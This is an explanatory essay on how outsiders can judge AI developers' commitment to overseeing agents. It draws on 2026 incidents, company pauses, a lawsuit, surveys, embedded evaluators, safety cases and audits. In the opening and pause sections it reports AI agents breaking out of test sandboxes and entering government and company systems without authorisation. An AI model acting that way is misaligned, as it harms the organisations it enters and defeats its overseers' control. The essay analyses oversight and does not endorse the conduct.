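In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Medicare files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. Some of the files were not public, but BOL News' *Open AI faces new scrutiny as rogue AI agents probe government websites* reports that officials found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. The public learned of the incident about three months later. By late October, after a review prompted by the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity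 by its agents.

With good upward reporting, someone would have told senior management in June, and management would have told Australia within days. The delay has two likely explanations. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI noticed what the agent had done, in which case the company needed better monitoring. Or perhaps someone noticed, but the news did not reach anyone who would act on it. At least the second problem affected the Hugging Face case, since the leaders handling the early July crash did not know about the agents' message board. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

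The safety committee depends on the same reporting. Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. Before OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, a director who had heard in June that an agent had entered a foreign government's website could have asked what other systems the agents had entered.

### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and it denied punishing them for raising concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

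Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his belief that the true reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. The three researchers say they talked to directors and senior executives about their contacts with outside groups. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang also says she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

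Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that gives investigators access to its systems has good reason to enforce its secrecy rules, but it could also use them as an excuse to get rid of critics. Either way, employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong may hesitate to take a problem to a director. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included an open dialogue between its safety staff and outside experts. It could support that dialogue by telling staff exactly which kinds of contact it allows.

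### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, the attorney general who negotiated California's agreement with OpenAI, sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the July break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He is asking the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

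OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has tested the allegations.

The dispute also concerns who can verify OpenAI's commitments. Bonta's office says the company has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the attorney general cannot get the details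 with his legal powers and a signed agreement, customers and journalists are unlikely to get them.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training or release of a model if the company lacked safeguards to match the model's abilities. The pause could have been very costly because it would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, however long that took.

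A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without this promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

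The argument is reasonable when a pause would only give the lead to someone worse. But if two equally advanced developers both follow this policy, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even if both have built a dangerous model and would be glad to stop. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether Anthropic had a lead, since that depends partly on models its competitors have not released.

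On 14 August, Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August, it revealed that it had paused some work after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* describes three pauses. Anthropic stopped outsiders' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and halted reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks. It used the time to improve its sandboxes and introduce live monitoring. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still paused until they had a manual review or better monitoring.

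The two statements do not necessarily conflict, because the first was about whether to stop work on whole models and the second was about particular tests and environments. But someone who read only the first would probably have thought Anthropic was carrying on as normal.

Anthropic lent about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. It also assigned researchers from pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its usual work. This rule is better than a fixed date because a team that is behind schedule has to stay until it finishes. If the 150 engineers each cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on this work, both of which are guesses, their pay would come to about $19 million, and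 the delayed features might cost more. Anthropic said METR would review its incidents independently, which could let an outsider check some of this.

### Meta's delayed model

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the whole industry did not need to slow down. He would have a point if every developer reliably held back its own unsafe models. His statement alone does not show how much safety contributed to Meta's delay, because companies also delay models that are unfinished or perform badly.

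### Does competition make one-sided commitments impossible?

Anthropic justified changing its policy with a version of a common claim, that a company cannot be careful unless its competitors are too. The events of 2026 contradict the strongest form of this claim. OpenAI paused some training while Anthropic was saying that it did not need to pause, and it later emerged that Anthropic had paused some of its own work. None of the companies waited for an agreement with its competitors.

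Most of these decisions, however, followed incidents that were already public or soon would be.

| Decision | What came before it | Who outside the company could check |
|---|---|---|
| Two delays requested by OpenAI's safety committee | Unknown, but both came before the July break-in | A court heard sworn testimony, without the details |
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face break-in and early test results for Astra | Nobody named by OpenAI |
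| Anthropic's pauses and staff moves | Break-ins that it disclosed in July | METR, in a planned review |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent that got online during training | METR and Redwood Research reviewed related systems but had not verified the fixes |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, during a run of disclosures about other agents | Nobody without access to the model |
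| Meta's delay of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, according to Zuckerberg | Nobody named by Meta |

A public incident can change how much a company expects to lose if it doesn't pause. Suppose a two-week pause costs a developer $300 million in delayed sales, and a serious break-in by its agents would cost it $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The pause pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 6 percentage points. Executives who put that chance at 2% would see no financial reason to pause. If an incident raised their estimate to 20%, a pause that halved the risk would save an expected $500 million, so they could decide to pause without caring any more about safety than before.

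Competition makes a pause more expensive. If a rival would use the two weeks to win customers permanently, the pause might cost $1 billion, and it would have to lower the risk by 20 points to be worthwhile. The higher cost may explain why the pauses were short and partial. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which made delays costly, although another break-in could have cost them more.

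Companies also compete for researchers, many of whom want their employer to be careful. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other safety or ethics staff. Freedman also expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts would last.

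The two delays that Kolter described came before the summer's break-ins, as did Anthropic's decision to offer a model called Claude Mythos only to approved organisations. Developers can evidently accept some commercial costs without a public scandal forcing them to. But a company can still sell a delayed model later, and a restricted one brings in some revenue. It is harder to find a case of a developer giving up its competitive position for long, and none of the pauses described here is one.

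Anthropic prefers a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", which would let a company pause without losing ground to rivals. It would matter most for long pauses. Each company can make short pauses on its own, and a shutdown mandate may cause less delay than a decision made after an incident. If OpenAI had stopped its tests in late May, when staff first saw agents online, it would have delayed some experiments, but by August it was holding back its largest training run.

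## What counts as evidence of commitment

Executives can say that safety comes first whether or not they intend to fund oversight, because saying it costs nothing. To tell which executives do intend to fund it, a customer, regulator or investor needs a costly signal, an action that the others would find too expensive to copy.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The paper describes costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without losing money, reputation or political support, and it distinguishes four kinds. The political scientist Kai Quek had developed two of these, installment costs and reducible costs, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021).

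The retailer that uses agents to issue refunds and pay suppliers could send all four.

| Kind of signal | When the company pays | Oversight example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A contract that pays a business customer $100,000 if the retailer cannot stop its agents within 15 minutes | The customer has to find out about the failure |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | $255,000 to build boundaries between agents | The company may still refuse to pay for upkeep |
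| Installment costs | Later, in stages | A three-year contract for outside shutdown tests, with no right to cancel | If the company can cancel, it has only announced a plan |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it recovers some of the money if it acts as promised | An approval screen that shows reviewers the evidence for each request | The company may recover the money in some other way |

A public promise binds a company only if breaking it has serious consequences. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause. The companies had written these pledges themselves and could rewrite them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents these changes as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before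 governments have a lasting replacement. A contract binds a company more firmly than a pledge because the other party has to agree to any change.

Reducible costs are less intuitive. Suppose a customer will give the retailer a contract worth $400,000 in profit if it believes that people really check the agents' work. The retailer can buy the approval screen for $500,000. If it has reviewers who use the screen, they save $300,000 of working time, so the net cost is $200,000, which the contract more than covers. A retailer that never meant to review anything would save no time and would spend $500,000 to earn $400,000, so it wouldn't buy the screen. The purchase is therefore evidence that the retailer means to review the agents' work. If the contract were worth $600,000, both kinds of retailer would buy the screen, and the purchase wouldn't help the customer tell them apart.

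Quek also tested the four kinds in experiments. Each made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but reducible costs could do so even when it was low. He was studying international relations, so the result may not fully apply to companies and their customers.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that openness can conflict with security. This conflict affects shutdown controls, since an attacker who knows the exact limit at which an agent stops could misuse it. Showing such details to an auditor would be safer than publishing them.

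### Six kinds of evidence

The evidence below runs from easiest to hardest to fake, based on how much a company with no interest in oversight would have to spend to produce the same record.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it misleads | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Leaders know that people expect oversight | Anyone can make them | The dated text and every later version |
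| Policies | Someone has written rules that staff can cite | Staff may have no time to follow them | The list of exceptions, with who allowed each one |
| Committees and job titles | Particular people have to answer for oversight | They may have no staff, or lose every argument | Written powers, a staff list, and minutes with the decisions taken |
| Budgets and staffing | People have time to do the work | Managers can relabel old jobs or cut the money mid-year | Actual spending, payroll, and requests per reviewer |
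| Tested controls | The controls worked at least once | Staff can prepare for a test they know about | Timed shutdown drills, including failures, and the share of planted errors caught |
| Choices made at a cost | Leaders put oversight first when it hurt | There may have been another reason for the choice | The original launch date, the reviewers' objection, and the minutes of the decision |

A lawyer can draft a policy in a few days, and four committee meetings a year might cost $100,000 in fees and preparation. Fourteen reviewers cost the retailer $1.68 million a year. Faking a drill would cost less than employing the reviewers, but someone would have to alter system logs and persuade the engineers to keep quiet, and a customer could ask to watch the next drill.

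The table ranks items only by how strongly they prove commitment, and a company still needs the ones near the top. Without a policy, for example, a reviewer would not know which payments to stop.

Some records are also more reliable than others. Board minutes are written after the meeting, perhaps with a lawsuit in mind. Payroll entries and a bank's time-stamped list of cancelled payments are better evidence because they were made for purposes other than showing commitment. An outsider should be suspicious of a drill record with no failures. A company that failed three of eight drills and repaired the fault each time has probably tested something difficult.

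Overruled launches are near the bottom of the table because delay is expensive, particularly for developers. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who was objecting to government restrictions on new models. Ball argues that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. Imbrie and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which held back its first Claude model until a rival had released something similar.

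Companies choose which of their sacrifices to publicise. In November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice. An auditor could settle this kind of argument by asking for a list of every launch that reviewers objected to, including those that went ahead anyway. If management delayed two launches out of two, it probably listens to its reviewers, but two out of 20 would be much weaker evidence.

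A sacrifice is also evidence of commitment only to the thing the company made it for. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. The loss is strong evidence that the company cared about those restrictions, since the customer could confirm it. But when interviewers later asked Amodei about the model's possible role in a military strike, he conceded that he did not know how it had been used. Oversight requires a company to know what its system does once a customer has it, and the refusal does not show that.

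### Why spending is a poor measure on its own

Companies' spending on oversight is hard to compare because they do not agree on what to count. One company might include only the people who review and test its agents, while another might add its lawyers, spam filters and ethics training for all staff. The second can report a larger figure even if nobody there has time to check a payment made by an agent.

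Oversight spending given only as a share of the AI budget doesn't show how much money is spent. The companies in KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026), a survey of large and medium-sized organisations, plan to spend an average of $188 million on AI over 12 months. One per cent of that would pay for 15 of the retailer's reviewers for a year. At a firm that spends $2 million on AI, one per cent would pay for one reviewer for two months.

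The share can also fall while spending on oversight rises. If a company raises its oversight budget from $2 million to $3 million while its total AI budget grows from $20 million to $60 million, the share drops from 10% to 5%. Whether this matters depends on where the rest of the increase went. If the agents now make three times as many risky requests, the company spends half as much on checking each one. If the increase went to a system that only summarises documents, the checks on payments may have improved.

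Many companies cannot calculate the share accurately. Only 35% of the leaders in KPMG's survey said they could fully see and actively monitor what their AI systems cost to run. Developers also rarely publish some of the most useful figures. For example, the Future of Life Institute could not assess how much developers invest in protecting their models from theft.

Even an accurate figure measures only the resources put into oversight. For example, the retailer's team of five prevented far more losses with an automated monitor than without one, though its salaries were the same.

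McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that organisations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI had significantly more mature practices and were far more likely to get large financial benefits from AI. The spending may well have helped, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of size. Only a large organisation can spend $25 million on this, and large organisations also have more lawyers, better data and more experience with computer security.

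### Incidents and quiet years

Incident counts, which people often use to judge oversight, can rise when oversight improves. Suppose a company's agents take 40 harmful actions in a year and staff notice a quarter of them, so the company reports ten incidents. It then pays for better monitoring and tighter limits. The next year the agents take 30 harmful actions and staff notice 80% of them, so the company reports 24. Reported incidents have more than doubled, even though harmful actions fell by a quarter.

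Anthropic and OpenAI would also have looked safer if they had not searched for problems. Anthropic reported three break-ins by its models only after it searched old test records, and OpenAI's own review led it to notify more than 100 organisations.

Punishing companies for high incident counts would encourage them to stop looking. Who found each incident and how long it took are more useful evidence. The monitoring is probably working if staff found 22 of the 24 within a day, but it is not if customers reported most of them weeks later. OpenAI linked its agents to the July break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, which counts against OpenAI's monitoring at the time, however many incidents it had in total.

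A quiet year, meaning one without a serious incident, is weak evidence that a company is careful, because serious incidents are rare even at careless companies. Suppose half of all companies are careful and have a 2% chance of a serious incident each year, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. A careful company then has a quiet year 98% of the time and a careless one 90%. Knowing only that a company had a quiet year raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90), or about 52%. After five quiet years the chance is about 60%. It would take 26 quiet years to reach 90%, and the company will have replaced its agents many times by then.

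These figures also depend on companies noticing every serious incident. If careless companies miss half of theirs, they will appear to have no serious incidents in 95% of years, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from one such year.

### Surveys of governance

McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in them. McKinsey scored their answers on four levels of maturity, and the average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. Only about 30% of organisations reached level three or higher in governing and controlling agents. Deloitte's survey of 24 countries found that 21% had a mature model, but the two consultancies define maturity differently, so the gap does not mean that governance improved.

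About 8% of McKinsey's respondents, or roughly 40 organisations, reported an AI incident. Almost 60% of those rated their organisation's response as satisfactory or negative. McKinsey treats this as a sign of poor preparation, although the figure includes those who rated the response satisfactory.

Organisations that had made someone clearly responsible for AI, such as a dedicated governance team or internal audit, averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those that had not. This fits the argument for assigning responsibility, but doing so is also part of mature governance, so the two measures were bound to overlap.

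KPMG's larger survey covered 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories between 28 April and 25 May 2026, at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million, or $1 billion in the US. Three-quarters said their chief executive actively owned AI as a strategic priority. When KPMG asked who was ultimately accountable for business decisions that used AI, only 24% named the chief executive or the executive committee, and 29% named another senior executive. The first answer alone would make leaders seem much more involved than the second does, though there may be nothing wrong with making another executive accountable.

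KPMG also asked leaders how easily staff can intervene in or pause AI-driven decisions. Only about a third rated their organisation "very clear" or well managed on this. Even that share may be too high, because a leader can think the procedure is clear without knowing whether anyone has tried it at night.

KPMG found that 49% of respondents had delayed or scaled back agents because the costs began to outweigh the value. Companies can evidently hold an agent back, but so many do it to save money that a delay alone is weak evidence of concern about oversight.

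Survey answers about human checks can change very quickly. In February and March, KPMG (2026) asked 237 leaders of large US organisations about their use of AI. According to KPMG's summary, 63% require a person to validate what agents produce, up from 22% a year earlier. A company can introduce such a requirement in a day without hiring any reviewers. In a smaller KPMG survey of 130 leaders, nearly half said they kept a person involved across high-risk workflows, while the rest did not report this.

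The sponsors of these surveys sell advice on AI, so they benefit if readers conclude that most companies need help. KPMG describes its services for building governance and controls in the same document as its findings. The respondents rated their own organisations, and in McKinsey's case often their own work, so they had a reason to be generous. These biases push in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large they are, so they may not cancel out.

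A better survey would collect facts that respondents can look up, such as the date of the last shutdown test, because these are harder to exaggerate than a maturity score.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He acknowledged a basic limitation of Anthropic's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

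The evaluators are supposed to verify that Anthropic follows its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training, according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators, for which Amodei gave METR as an example, would have desks, badges, company laptops and access comparable to that of internal risk teams. They could talk directly to employees and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable.

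Sam Altman said OpenAI would "do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the law should require them.

Giving evaluators desks and laptops costs a developer very little. The greater harm would come later, if the evaluators found something bad and published it. A company with a lot to hide should expect more of that harm, so making the offer is a way for a developer to tie its own hands. The strength of this commitment depends on whether the company can end the arrangement after a bad report, which it presumably can while the arrangement is voluntary.

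The rule on redactions will also be hard to apply. Suppose evaluators find a flaw that lets agents escape from a sandbox. The finding is unfavourable, and publishing the details would help attackers. The company could redact too much without readers knowing. A government institute could read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions were fair.

Access to employees helps only if they dare to talk, and OpenAI's staff may hesitate after the dismissals of the three safety researchers.

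Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. That comparison should lower expectations a little, because US examiners were working inside Wells Fargo during years when its staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to trust them, or look only at what the staff show them. Rotating the evaluators would help, although each new one would need months to learn how the company works.

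Infobae correctly objects that the plan lets others watch Anthropic but does not slow it down. Outsiders still need someone to do that watching if they want to know whether the company keeps its other promises.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writer divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the refund agent, the claims might be that it cannot reach the payroll files, that staff will notice unusual refunds within ten minutes, and that they can stop all payments within 15 minutes after that. The evidence would be an access test, alarm records and a timed drill. A critic can attack one claim, for instance by pointing out that the drill took place before the retailer connected the agent to a new bank.

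OpenAI wants developers to complete documentation before they continue the kind of training it had paused. This would give leaders a reason to pay for drills and tests, because without them the documentation would contain little evidence.

Safety cases are common in industries such as offshore oil, and they can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the safety case had suffered from a general assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An independent adviser had signed it off without checking it properly.

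Developers of AI agents may be tempted to make the same assumption after a few years without incidents. A safety case is stronger evidence of commitment if its reader can refuse permission and the company can produce an earlier version that a reader rejected.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades AI developers twice a year and published its latest index in July 2026. Seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public information up to 3 June and questionnaire answers from five of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C. Of the other seven companies, only Google DeepMind and Meta got better than a D.

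Some of the recommendations are useful for judging commitment because they concern authority. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. It also notes that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could halt a release without its executives' agreement. The questionnaire covers financial ties between developers and the people who evaluate their models.

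The Future of Life Institute chooses its own graders and publishes the results, so the companies cannot suppress a bad grade, but the graders see much less than an embedded evaluator would. The institute states that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that publishes a lot may therefore get a better grade than one that does equally good work in private. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

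The institute's own views also affect the index. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably oppose the ban and still oversee its agents well. The evidence also predates the July break-in and the pauses that followed, so the grades do not reflect some of the most important events.

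### Paid audits

Most auditors work for the company they are checking, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this affects what they report. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and three other economists (2013) arranged for some factories to get a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and for other people to recheck some of the readings. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced pollution. The economists changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

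An AI auditor has no smokestack emissions to measure, and writing a vague report about oversight may be easier than falsifying a reading. The invoice company could still copy parts of the design. Its board, rather than the head of accounts payable, could choose the auditor, pay the full fee whatever the result, and have someone else repeat a few of the tests. For AI developers, a regulator could assign the auditor. The Decoder reported that Amodei called in June for mandatory tests by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models.

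| Outside check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may see | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, while the arrangement is voluntary | About as much as internal risk staff | The evaluators, though the developer may remove sensitive details |
| Safety case | Whoever has to approve it, if anyone does | The evidence that the company puts in | Usually the company, unless a law requires publication |
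| AI Safety Index | The Future of Life Institute | Public information and companies' answers | The Future of Life Institute |
| Paid audit | Usually the company | What the contract allows | Usually the company |

### Two companies with the same policy

Alder and Birch are two invented insurers whose AI agents pay claims. Under their identical oversight policies, a person must approve any payout above $5,000, staff must test the shutdown every year, and the head of risk may ask for a launch to be delayed. At each company, 600 payouts a day need approval, and a proper review takes six minutes.

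| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported oversight budget | $1.3 million | $1.5 million |
| Full-time reviewers | 10 | 3 |
| Time available per payout | 6 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Planted false claims caught | 58% of 400 | Never tested |
| Shutdown drills | Two at night, without warning: 47 minutes, then 12 | One in office hours, with warning: 4 minutes |
| Incidents reported | 14 | 2 |
| New agents launched on time | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

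Alder shows stronger evidence of commitment than Birch, although Birch has a larger budget, fewer known incidents and a faster drill. Birch spends $360,000 on three reviewers and the rest of its budget on lawyers and a team that writes policies. It timed its drill until the agent's dashboard stopped showing activity, while Alder kept timing until the bank confirmed that no more payments could leave. Alder's first drill was also slow because a password had expired. Alder found 13 of its 14 incidents itself, while customers reported both of Birch's.

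Alder's late launch is the best evidence of its commitment. The head of risk found that a new agent accepted altered photographs of damaged cars. The minutes record that the finance director expected a six-week delay to cost $900,000, and that the chief executive approved the delay anyway. Alder had already advertised the launch date, so it could not have invented the delay afterwards. The customer should still check that the software was otherwise ready.

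Birch's on-time launches are harder to interpret, since all five agents may have been fine. The customer could ask for the risk reports that Birch wrote before each launch. If the reports contain no serious objection and an outside tester agrees, the launches do not count against Birch. The launches do count against Birch if two of the reports contain warnings that reviewers cannot keep up and the minutes record only "concerns noted".

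The customer could also ask both companies to run a drill that evening while its staff watched, and to let it plant 100 false claims. To give every payout six minutes, Birch would need seven more reviewers, at a total of $840,000 a year. If the customer's business is worth $500,000 a year in profit, Birch will not hire seven reviewers just to win that business. But if the customer accounts for only 60 of the 600 payouts, Birch could pass the test by hiring one reviewer for those, at $120,000 a year. The customer would get the oversight it asked for, but Birch's other customers would still get two minutes per payout.
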